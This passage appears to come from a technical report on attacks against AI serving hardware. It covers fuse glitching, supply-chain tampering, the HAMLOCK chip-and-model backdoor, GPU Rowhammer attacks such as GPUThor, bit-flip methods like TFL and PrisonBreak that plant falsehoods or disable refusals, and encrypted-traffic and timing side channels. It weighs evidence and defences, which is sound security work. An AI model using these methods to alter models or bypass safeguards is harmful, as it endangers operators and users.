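NVIDIA called the scenarios hypothetical, said the industry already knew about everything in them, and pointed out that strong memory access protections can block the attack. CNN consulted two outside experts, who found the work credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as any other direct memory access attack. So the demonstration is better evidence of what such an attack could do to a model than of a new weakness. It also doesn't show how many AI servers run with those protections off, which an operator would want to know.

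Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software that checks the firmware and components of AI servers, and had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups the previous December (Eclypsium, 2025).

A CVM with GPU-CC should stop this attack, because a DPU cannot reach the CVM's private memory or the weights in the GPU's protected region. That protection would weaken if the customer admitted the DPU to the CVM to speed up traffic between servers, because the customer would then have to trust the DPU's firmware. Lyakhov's Eclypsium talk, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, shows why that is a real concern by demonstrating a way around secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, followed by an attack on the host's memory.

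### A voltage fault that wrote locked fuses

Fuses, which sit below the firmware, are tiny elements in a chip that the factory can change only once. They hold settings as well as secrets such as the GPU's identity key. In November 2026 a researcher known as Kate showed that she could write fuses that NVIDIA had locked on the GA100, the chip in its A100 data-centre GPU.

Kate worked on the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card that uses the same chip with most of its memory disabled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*, the chip has 16,384 fuses, which control the memory, computing units and links. She briefly disturbed the supply voltage while the chip was starting, and the fuse controller then accepted writes it should have refused. Nine of her ten cards went from 8 GB of usable memory to 80 GB, and the tenth reached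 64 GB.

TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that unlocking each card took between one and 48 hours and needed physical rework. According to the article, the fault was useful because of a design flaw in the GA100, where blowing more fuses can remove restrictions. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so a safe design lets each one only add restrictions.

This does not show that anyone can extract the identity key of an H100, a B200 or a Rubin GPU. Kate wrote settings, but extracting a key requires reading a secret. The GA100 also predates GPU-CC, and NVIDIA may have changed the fuse controller since. The result justifies testing later chips for the same fault, but it is not evidence that they have it.

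In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) used voltage faults to run their own code on the security processors of AMD's Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips. They could then install their own security firmware and decrypt a virtual machine's memory. AMD uses bit 5 of the platform information to show that a server has the fix for a more recent physical attack on this processor.

Physical access may not always be necessary, either. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* describes an earlier method, based on a paper by Jon Pry, that bypassed the GA100's security microprocessor with software alone. It restored up to 64 GB of memory, but this, too, is no evidence either way about the keys in later GPUs.

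If someone extracted a GPU's identity key, they could imitate that GPU on any computer until NVIDIA revoked its certificate. An attacker who can already forge the processor's report has less need for the key, because they can use a genuine GPU report from another machine, as TEE.fail did.

### Tampering before delivery

An attacker in the supply chain could alter a board, substitute a counterfeit part or add a hidden circuit to a chip. A buyer can check for such changes in several ways, but each misses some.

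| Check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A fake GPU without a genuine key; unsigned firmware | An altered board; a hidden circuit in a genuine chip |
| Inventory of parts and firmware | Unexpected parts; known bad or altered firmware | Parts that imitate the expected answers |
| Photographs or X-rays of the board | Added or substituted components | Changes inside a chip |
| Analysis of the chip's design files | Extra circuits in the design | Changes that the factory makes later |
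| Cutting open sample chips | Altered circuits in those samples | Other chips in the same delivery |

Eclypsium says its inventory check can identify tampered and counterfeit components. Apple photographs the components of its AI servers before sealing them. Both methods are most useful when the buyer has a reliable record of what the server should contain.

Counterfeit parts can fail early, and they might also be able to attack the BMC from inside the server. Power supplies, network cards and other parts send descriptions of themselves to the BMC over an internal management bus, and Moore found that nothing on this bus authenticates them. The BMC's software also mishandles some malformed descriptions, which a counterfeit part might be able to exploit.

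Hidden circuits are the hardest to find. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes VeriChat, a tool from the University of Florida that examines chip design files. Its developers hid a circuit in part of an AES encryption unit. When three particular bytes arrived in order, the circuit began to leak the secret key, one bit at a time, through a status light. VeriChat flagged memory elements that the unit did not need, then confirmed the leak by simulation and mathematical proof. Because the team planted the circuit itself, the test is weak evidence of how well the tool would find an unfamiliar one.

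The trigger was also unrealistically short. Three bytes have $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, possible values. A simulation may never hit the right one by chance, but a chip that processes a billion random bytes per second would hit it about 60 times a second, and someone would probably notice. A 16-byte trigger would practically never occur by accident, so ordinary testing would be very unlikely to find it.

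A hidden circuit could also target the model. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports on HAMLOCK, an attack developed at the Universities of Tennessee and Florida that splits a backdoor between an image classifier and the chip that runs it. The attacker alters at most three neurons to give unusually high values when an image contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square. One circuit in the chip detects those values, and another forces the wrong answer.

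The simplest version of the attack made the model misclassify every image with the trigger. Without the malicious chip, the altered model misclassified fewer than 1% of them, and two standard tools for finding backdoors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, detected nothing. Retraining the model did not remove the backdoor. But the attacker has to alter both the model and the chip, which is more plausible for a freely downloadable model than for one whose developer guards the weights. The attack would probably be harder on a GPU, where software decides which circuits compute which neurons.

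HAMLOCK and the circuit in the VeriChat test were built in laboratories, and neither is evidence that anyone has shipped a tampered AI chip. The iLOBleed implant was found in real servers, but it targeted general-purpose machines and is not an example of factory tampering. A lack of public cases in AI hardware would not be very reassuring, because a buyer who checks only firmware and attestation reports would not see a well-hidden circuit.

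Stolen design documents could make tampering easier. In December 2026 a criminal group called INC Ransom claimed to have taken 650 GB of NVIDIA's data, including board designs, parts lists and firmware for management controllers. A researcher quoted in Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* said attackers could use such data against the supply chain or to sell counterfeits. The theft is unconfirmed. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026), the files may be the same ones another group claimed to have stolen in November. NVIDIA said then that it had found "no indication" that its systems were affected.

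## Can an attacker alter a model by disturbing its memory?

On some workstation GPUs, a program with no special privileges can change another program's data by reading its own memory very quickly. Researchers have used this to ruin image classifiers and to take over the server that holds the GPU. Two studies found no such changes on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they covered only two older GPU models.

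### How reading one row changes another

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the memory on many workstation GPUs. Reading from a row opens the whole row and slightly disturbs the charge in its neighbours. If a program opens the same row many thousands of times between two refreshes, the bit in a weak cell nearby can flip. Access rules do not prevent this attack, called Rowhammer, because the attacker reads only memory they are allowed to read.

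Chipmakers added a defence called target row refresh (TRR), which tracks which rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at a time, so an attacker can overload it by also opening many decoy rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) found that the GDDR6 memory on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 seemed to track 16 rows in each bank, a separately operating block of the chip.

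### One bit in one weight

FP16, a common 16-bit number format, has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent $e$ and ten for the fraction $f$. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

$$\pm\, 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right).$$

A weight of 0.5 has $e = 14$ and $f = 0$. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits.

| Bit that flips | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | New value |
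|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 | 01110 | 0000000001 | 0.5005 |
| Sign | 1 | 01110 | 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 | 01111 | 0000000000 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |

Almost all trained weights are smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it usually multiplies the weight by 65,536. One such weight can outweigh everything else in its layer.

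GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar hammered four memory banks of an A6000 for 30 hours each and found eight bit flips. In their scenario, the attacker and the victim take turns on one GPU with error correction off. The attacker releases memory that contains a known weak cell, and the victim's program receives that memory and stores model weights in it.

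The researchers attacked five image classifiers this way. Two of the bit flips they tried changed the top exponent bit, and the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet50, fell from 80.26% to as little as 0.02%. Two others changed bits in the fraction and made almost no difference. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, with the weights in a different position each time. On average, eight attempts were enough. The researchers did not test a language model.

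### From a damaged weight to control of the server

A GPU also keeps its page tables in its own memory, and a bit flip in the right entry can give an attacker access to the tables. The attacker can then rewrite them to read or change anything in the GPU's memory, including a model's weights and users' prompts. The attacker may then be able to reach the host's memory through direct memory access.

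Three teams demonstrated this in 2026, in attacks called GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. Schneier (2026) notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that GDDRHammer and GeForge could take over the host only if the IOMMU, which limits the memory that each device can reach, was off, as it is by default on many machines. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports gaining control of the host with the IOMMU on, apparently because the GPU's driver trusts data that the GPU can alter. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPUBreach also stole secret keys from NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography.

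Later in the year, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more flips and got past error correction as well.

| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, 2025 | 16 | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge, 2026 | 18 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach, 2026 | 45 | Control of the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer, 2026 | 758 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off |
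| GPUThor, 2026 | 114,488 | Control of the host despite error correction |

The figures come from the GPUThor paper. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports about a third more flips for GDDRHammer than the paper does, but this does not change the ranking.

On four card models, GPUThor caused about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. The researchers extrapolated these rates from four banks on each card, though the cards' memory sizes imply 256 to 384 banks each. Their headline figure of 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. When they ran both attacks on the same card, GPUThor produced 2,602 times as many flips on the A6000 and 143 times as many on the A5000.

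The increase comes from spending more of the attack's time on the attacking row and less on decoys. GPUHammer opened the attacking row no more often than each decoy, about 16,000 times between refreshes, which was little more than the 12,300 needed for the weakest cell in its tests. Lin and colleagues worked out that the chip's early refresh probably acts only once in every 72 refresh intervals, which let them open the attacking row as many as 110,000 times.

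### Why GPUThor gets past error correction

When GPUHammer appeared, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) on workstation and data-centre cards from Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. On the A6000, ECC appears to store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The GPU corrects a single flipped bit in this group, and detects two flipped bits but cannot correct them. Three flips can look like a single flip elsewhere, in which case the GPU mistakenly flips a correct bit and continues with four wrong bits.

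The code works well when flips are rare, because two seldom fall in the same group. If $n$ flips land at random among $W$ groups, the expected number of pairs is about $n^2/2W$. GPUThor caused 14,311 flips per bank on the A6000, and a bank has about 8.4 million groups:

$$\frac{14{,}311^2}{2 \times 8.4 \times 10^6} \approx 12.$$

Lin and colleagues found an average of 13 per bank, so chance alone accounts for nearly all of them. With GPUHammer's two flips per bank, the same formula gives a probability of about one in four million.

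With ECC off, the attack caused 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte groups on the four cards. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the doubles and both triples. With ECC on, the same attack was repeated on four banks of the A6000. The GPU reported 94 errors that it could not correct, about one per hour of hammering, and treated one triple flip as successfully corrected.

Both silent and detected errors made it possible to take control of the host. Silent errors were easier to use because the GPU kept running, and they worked with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the GPU shuts down everything running on it about 10 milliseconds later, and programs can still use the corrupted data until then. Taking over the host took less than one millisecond, but the attack using detected errors needed the IOMMU to be off. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable positions.

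An attacker who only wants to stop a service has an easier job. Each uncorrectable error on these cards requires a GPU reset, and at the rate measured, the machine would be down for about 5.5 hours a day. The damage can also be expensive for NVIDIA, since the A6000 reported that it was eligible for warranty replacement after 18 hours.

NVIDIA has since changed its advice and now tells customers not to rely on ECC alone, according to a summary of its notice by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for researchers. NVIDIA also advises them to turn on the IOMMU, monitor memory errors, review how they share GPUs, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. It says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is true of the version of the attack that uses detected errors, but GPUBreach and GPUThor's silent error both worked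 with the IOMMU on.

### Which GPUs are vulnerable?

GPUThor worked on four cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all of them Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6. The researchers could test the attack on ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud company that did not let them turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless describes the ECC attack as working on all four.

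They also tested one gigabyte of memory on each of several other GPUs and found no bit flips. These GPUs included the A10 and a laptop RTX 3080, which are also Ampere chips with GDDR6, and several cards from the next generation, Ada. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, counts Ada among the generations at risk from GDDRHammer, but reports demonstrations only on Ampere cards, including the older RTX 3060.

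**HBM in data-centre GPUs.** Lin, Qu and Saileshwar hammered four banks of an A100 (HBM2e), and the GPUThor team tested an A30 (HBM2). Neither team saw a bit flip. According to the GPUHammer website, the H100 is "currently" unaffected, but neither paper reports testing it or any later data-centre GPU.

HBM can in principle be disturbed too. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite laboratory tests in which HBM2 cells flipped after about 20,000 activations, not far above the A6000's threshold. The A100 and A30 may have a better refresh defence, or one that takes a different pattern of decoys to defeat. HBM2e and later versions also correct errors inside the memory chip, which could have hidden single flips from the researchers. GPUThor showed on GDDR6 that this kind of correction can fail once flips become common. The A100 and its successors can confine a detected error to the program that hit it, which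 makes it harder to crash the whole GPU.

**GPUs in confidential mode.** GPU-CC never shares a GPU between CVMs, so other customers cannot run a program there to hammer its memory. The host cannot do so either, because it lacks the keys to send the GPU commands. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar conclude that this mode blocks their attack between customers, but they did not test it. The mode would not stop a program inside the CVM from hammering the GPU's memory. That matters little for a chatbot whose users can only send text, but more for a service that lets users, or AI agents working for them, run their own GPU code.

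GPU-CC would not necessarily detect a bit flip either. It checks data on the way to the GPU, so only ECC could detect a change to weights already in the H100's memory.

A hostile host could instead try to hammer the server's ordinary memory while the weights pass through it. Researchers have flipped bits in some modules of DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Memory encryption prevents precise changes but makes crude damage easier, because one flip in the ciphertext scrambles a whole 16-byte block. The block holds eight 16-bit weights, and each has an even chance of ending up with its top exponent bit set. In 255 cases out of 256, at least one of the eight will therefore have a magnitude of 2 or more, and usually far more. On Intel's TDX, the optional cryptographic integrity mode should catch the change.

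### Choosing flips that change one answer

A wildly wrong weight is easy to notice because the model starts producing nonsense. A more careful attacker would want the model to behave normally except on a chosen subject. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) presents a method for finding bit flips that do this, and also describes earlier attacks on language models with other aims.

| Attack | Flips | Effect |
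|---|---|---|
| SBFA | 1 | Severe damage to the whole model |
| GenBFA | As few as 3 | Malfunction |
| PrisonBreak | Fewer than 25 | Answers harmful requests that the model would normally refuse |
| SilentStriker | 50 | Fluent but wrong answers in general |
| TFL | 3–14 | Chosen wrong answers to two questions |

The two questions were "Who was the first president of the United States?" and "Which mountain is the highest?" The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B, for example, to answer "William Henry Harrison" and "Mount Chimborazo". They needed a copy of the weights for the search, which makes freely downloadable models the easiest targets.

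TFL chooses one flip at a time. It first calculates a loss $L$, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give the false answers. For each weight $w$ it considers, it then estimates how much a flip that changes the weight by $\Delta w$ could affect the loss:

$$\text{impact} = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right| \times |\Delta w|.$$

It excludes any flip that would take a weight outside the normal range for its layer, such as the jump from 0.5 to 32,768. From the 100 flips with the highest impact, it picks the one that best balances promoting the false answers with preserving performance on unrelated text or questions. It then repeats the process on the altered model, for up to 50 flips. Finding each flip took about seven minutes on a server with two A100s.

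The table shows how the altered models did on other tests, in versions with 8-bit weights.

| Model | Flips | Reading (DROP) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 56% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 76% | 81% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 62% | 65% | 52% |

Guo and colleagues say the attack causes little or no damage elsewhere, but their main comparison omits the unaltered models' scores. It does include the same models' scores after PrisonBreak, which were 61%, 68% and 71% on general knowledge. If the tests were comparable, TFL lowered each model's general knowledge score by at least 19 percentage points. It seems to have affected reading and mathematics less. A service that tested its model regularly might notice the loss, but a user asking a few questions probably would not.

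The method also works much better for plausible falsehoods. Making Qwen3-8B name Harrison as the first president took one bit flip, while the invented answer "Sakiko" took eight. Invented answers to both questions took 32 flips, and the mathematics score fell to 60%. Protecting only the model's last layer, which scores the possible next tokens, did not prevent the attack. The attack then took 17 flips on the 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B and five on the bfloat16 version.

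### Flips in software and flips in memory

These results come mostly from simulation. Guo and colleagues searched for the flips by editing weights in software on the A100s. They then used Rowhammer on a desktop computer with a 2012 Intel processor and two 4 GB modules of DDR3, an old type of memory. They also tested a newer DDR4 module, but did not hammer GPU memory. Eight gigabytes is too little to hold any of the three models in full alongside an operating system, so the hardware test is better evidence that Rowhammer can flip chosen bits than that it can make a running model give false answers.

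The combination would be harder on a GPU because the attacker needs weak cells in the right places. The researchers could flip about 5.5 million cells in the DDR3 modules, half of them from 0 to 1. The processor places data in pages of 4 KB, or 32,768 bits, so each chosen bit would flip the right way in about 80 pages on average. GPUs often use 2 MB pages, with 16.8 million bits each. At GPUThor's rate, an A5000 has about 9 million weak cells. If half flip in each direction, a given bit has roughly a one-in-four chance of matching a cell that flips the right way, and three bits together have a chance of under 2%. An attacker who could shift the model within its pages, or choose among several sets of flips, would have more chances to find a match.

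Nobody appears to have used Rowhammer on a GPU to implant a chosen falsehood in a language model. Researchers have used it in GPU memory to damage image classifiers and, more seriously, to gain control of page tables. An attacker with that control can overwrite the model's weights directly instead of relying on lucky bit flips.

### What the defences cost

ECC is still worth turning on. GPUThor took about one minute to gain control through an A6000 without ECC, but with ECC on, the researchers first spent four days finding usable errors without triggering the GPU's repair system. On the same card, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar measured a slowdown of 3 to 10% in machine-learning programs, and ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory. The GPU counts the errors it corrects, so an operator can look for a sudden rise, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. Codes that correct several flips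 would be stronger but would use more memory and bandwidth.

A lasting fix has to prevent the bit flips. One proposal, per-row activation counting, tracks how often each row is opened, so decoys cannot hide the rows under attack. A related feature, refresh management, gives the memory extra time to refresh rows near heavy activity, and Sims reports that it is already part of the GDDR6 standard. Owners cannot add either defence to an existing card, because it has to be built into the memory chips, which are soldered to the board.

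The most practical protection for a company that serves a language model is not to share its GPUs. Rowhammer requires the attacker to run a program on the same GPU, which they can't do by sending a prompt. The company still has to keep untrusted code off the GPU, including code that the model writes.

The operator can also check whether the weights have changed by hashing them again and comparing the result with the original hash. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara of Intel note that a CPU can take several minutes to hash a 100 GB model. The CPU also checks a copy in its own memory, so it misses any change to the weights after they reach the GPU. The researchers propose hashing the weights on the GPU instead.

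They give a target of under a millisecond per gigabyte, which seems optimistic. SHA-256 needs roughly 35 operations per byte, and an H100's integer units can do about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ per second. Hashing 70 GB of weights would therefore take at least

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 35}{1.5 \times 10^{13}} \approx 0.16\ \text{s}.$$

Checking the weights against their hashes once a minute would use about 0.3% of the GPU's time, but an altered model could write more than 2,500 tokens in each conversation before the next check. Checking every second would shorten the gap but use 16% of the GPU's time. Spoczynski and Melara arrange the hashes in a tree, so that after an update the owner has to rehash only the parts that changed. This doesn't help much against Rowhammer, because a malicious bit flip could be anywhere and the GPU has to reread all the weights to find it. The tree does show which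 part is damaged, so the operator can reload that part from a clean copy.

Rechecking works best against an attacker who can only flip a few bits. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables could alter the checking program, or restore the weights just before each check. Spoczynski and Melara expect hardware attestation to protect the check, but their design needs Intel's TDX Connect to do this. The check also covers only data that should stay the same. The KV cache changes with every token, so the operator has no known-good hash to compare it with.

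## What leaks even when the traffic is encrypted?

Encryption hides what a message contains, but not how long it is, when it crosses the link or where it comes in a sequence. Someone who shares a machine with the victim can also notice contention, the slowdown when two programs try to use the same hardware at once.

Language models leak more this way than most programs because they produce text one token at a time, and most services send each token as soon as it is ready. One reply can therefore produce hundreds of packets, each with its own length and arrival time. The timing also depends on the text, because many servers have a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check together, so predictable phrases arrive in bursts. The unencrypted headers and pointers that Gu and colleagues found in GPU-CC are another leak of this kind, on the link between the processor and the GPU.

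### From packet lengths to words

TLS adds a fixed number of bytes to whatever it encrypts. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that each packet from DeepSeek's chatbot held one token and 102 bytes of other data. If the chatbot tells a patient "You should see a doctor today," an eavesdropper can subtract 102 bytes from the size of each packet to get the length of each token in the reply.

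| Token | Characters, with the space before it | Packet length in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| You | 3 | 105 |
| should | 7 | 109 |
| see | 4 | 106 |
| a | 2 | 104 |
| doctor | 7 | 109 |
| today | 6 | 108 |
| . | 1 | 103 |

An eavesdropper subtracts 102 from each length and gets 3, 7, 4, 2, 7, 6, 1. "You should eat a banana today." fits these numbers equally well, but a medical chatbot is less likely to write it. A language model can rank the candidates, and each further sentence rules out more of them.

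Putting several tokens in one packet hides their individual lengths, but not necessarily their number. DeepSeek's programming interface (API) added 264 bytes to each token, so an 804-byte packet had to contain three tokens totaling 12 characters.

Weiss and colleagues demonstrated the basic attack in 2024. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

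### Whisper Leak: finding one subject in the traffic

An eavesdropper may only want to know who is asking about a forbidden subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) at Microsoft tested whether encrypted traffic reveals this, using 28 commercial models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and tested them on 20 versions the classifiers had not seen.

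The score combines the share of target conversations the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing about 50%. The score was above 97% for 17 of the 28 models.

| Model | Estimated tokens per packet | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 98.6% |
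| Anthropic Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% |

About half of the conversations in this test were on the target subject, a much higher share than in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to one target conversation per 10,000 others. They report that, for 17 models, an attacker could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

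The test is too small to support that claim. It apparently included about 2,340 unrelated questions, because one false alarm among that many would give exactly the 10.5% precision McDonald and Bar Or list for several models. Even with no false alarms in 2,340 questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 800. At that rate, an eavesdropper who found a fifth of the target conversations would get about 64 false alarms for each one found. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading. The attack is more worrying when the eavesdropper already suspects someone and can watch many of that person's conversations.

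### What the providers changed

Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, responded to the 2024 attack by adding random-length text to each packet. After Microsoft's researchers warned the industry in June 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding. xAI and Mistral also deployed fixes that year, while some other providers declined or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

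| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger packets |
| Five tokens per packet | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Batching worked much better on most of the other models they tried. They think padding probably makes the attack impractical for now, although it doesn't change the timing.

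A provider's padding also protects only the provider's own link. Many chatbots are websites that fetch text from a provider's API and stream it again to the user over a second link. Zhang and colleagues used classifiers to identify the topic of medical conversations from ten options. The classifiers were right 73% of the time on traffic from GPT-4o's API, which batches tokens, and 92% of the time on traffic from a chatbot built on it, which sent tokens one by one. The researchers examined seven common arrangements and found full protection, from batching combined with padding, only in the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves.

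Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover whole conversations. Their attacker, an ordinary customer of the same application, first holds thousands of conversations with it and records them along with their traffic. A language model then writes answers that fit the victim's packet lengths, and another guesses the question. The attacker sends that guess to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's, and tries again. They report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. But the questions came from structured medical and legal datasets, and the attacker had examples of the same kind. Open-ended conversations would probably be harder to recover.

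Later work inferred other information from encrypted traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models on their own server. Their classifier could tell which model was in use with 97.7% accuracy, and which of six types of prompt was sent with 76.7%. It could also tell which of ten tasks a team of AI agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy. Every exchange in these tests belonged to a category the classifier had already seen, so the results overstate what an observer of the open internet would learn.

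GPU-CC has no effect on any of these attacks, because a server would send the same packets with or without it. The operator of a relay like Apple's, who knows each user's address, could also carry out the attacks if the service streams its answers without padding.

### Timing another user's cache

Another user can attack without seeing any of the victim's traffic. Many services keep the KV cache of recent prompts and reuse it when a new prompt starts the same way, which makes the first token arrive sooner. An attacker can find out what someone else has asked by sending guesses and timing the replies.

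*Mirage* (2026) presents a defence that makes a reply from the cache look like an ordinary one. If a request arrives at time $t_0$ and the model has token $i$ ready at time $a_i$, the service sends that token at

$$e_i = a_i + \max\bigl(0,\ \tau - (a_1 - t_0)\bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is a target delay based on requests that did not use the cache. If the first token is ready after 0.2 seconds and the target is 0.9, every token goes out 0.7 seconds late. Delaying only the first token would not work, because the following ones would pile up behind it and come out in a burst. The GPU still saves work, but users lose the faster start. *Mirage* also has to aim for the slow end of the normal range, the 97th percentile, because shorter delays left differences that an attacker could detect. A service that gave each user a separate cache would avoid the problem but have to repeat more work.

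### Another customer on the same machine

Three studies show what a customer can learn from contention with a neighbour. None of them tested confidential mode.

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on NVLink using two old GPU models, the P100 and V100. A spy program repeatedly sent small messages between two GPUs and timed them. The messages took longer when a victim used the same link, and the pattern of delays identified which of 18 scientific and machine-learning programs was running. The identification score was about 97% with two V100s but fell to 73% with eight. None of the victim programs was a language model.

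The researchers also rented a server from Google and divided it into two virtual machines with two GPUs each. They read NVLink's traffic counters from one and identified which of 50 cartoon characters the other was drawing, with a score of 89%. NVIDIA had released a driver that can restrict these counters, but a customer who controls a virtual machine can install an older one. Blocking the counters did not stop the attack between programs in the same virtual machine, which still scored 83% using timing alone. GPU-CC disables performance counters, and Hopper's multi-GPU mode gives one customer the whole NVLink network, so this attack should not work there.

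Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, attacked the GH200, which joins NVIDIA's Grace processor to a Hopper GPU. NVIDIA lets operators divide this GPU into partitions that are supposed to be isolated, but they share 256 counters that track how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory. When a count reaches 256, the driver moves the data to the GPU. Customers in separate containers also share this driver. A spy repeatedly triggers moves of its own data and measures how long each one takes. The moves take longer when the victim's program is keeping the driver busy.

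The classifier identified which of 20 language models the victim was running with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained it at one cloud provider and tested it at another. They also estimated how many tokens the model had processed, with an average error of 4.6.

That last figure comes from only 20 prompts to a model with one billion weights, which handled one request at a time. The spy recognised the end of an answer by the pattern the program made as it shut down. A commercial server keeps running between requests and handles many at once, so the spy would probably learn much less. Confidential mode was unavailable because Grace does not support it. Giving each customer a whole GPU and driver would remove the shared parts, but the provider would have to rent out larger units.

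Even separate GPUs can share the server's ordinary memory, called host memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program on one GPU that timed its own reads from host memory while a language model ran on another. The program's reads slowed down when the model wrote to many different pages of host memory. The length of each slow period correlated with the length of the model's answer, with a correlation of up to 0.99.

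The attack failed on three of nine runs with larger models, because the spy could not tell where one request ended and the next began. The correlation also fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model determined when its output ended. If a model's refusals were short, the spy could sometimes tell that a user had asked something forbidden. The spy was right 95.5% of the time with a very small model, but only 65 to 82% of the time with a model of 14 billion weights, for which one of three runs failed. Mistral-7B rarely refused, so there was little to detect.

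All the victims kept part of the model in host memory. A standard vLLM server that moved only its KV cache there leaked nothing measurable, even when it handled 48 requests at once. Song and colleagues suggest that its writes came in bursts too short to produce a signal.

Turning off the IOMMU removed the signal, but this is a poor defence because the IOMMU also blocks more serious attacks. Placing the two customers on separate memory controllers worked almost as well, reducing the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. Having the victim access a constant 256 MB of memory, whatever it is doing, reduced the spy's accuracy to chance but uses memory bandwidth. GPU-CC might weaken the signal because its staging buffer reuses a limited area of memory. If so, giving the GPU direct access to the CVM's memory could bring the leak back.

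### The host watches a confidential virtual machine

The most revealing attacks come from the host, and they worked with Intel TDX turned on. The host cannot read a CVM's memory but still manages it, so it can temporarily block a page and detect when the CVM next tries to use that page.

The tokeniser, the program that converts text to token numbers, is an easy target. It starts with single characters and repeatedly looks up neighbouring pairs in a table to see which to merge. For "cat", it would look up "ca" and "at". If it then looks up "ca" together with "t", it must have merged "c" and "a". Each table entry stays at the same memory address while the server runs, so someone who sees which addresses the tokeniser reads can work out the merges and recover the text.

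*OTRO* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) describes an earlier attack, TDXRay, that reconstructed prompts from the tokeniser's lookups with over 90% similarity to the originals. A GPU in confidential mode does not prevent this, because the tokeniser runs on the CPU. Running the tokeniser on the GPU would hide the lookups, but it was 632 times slower there.

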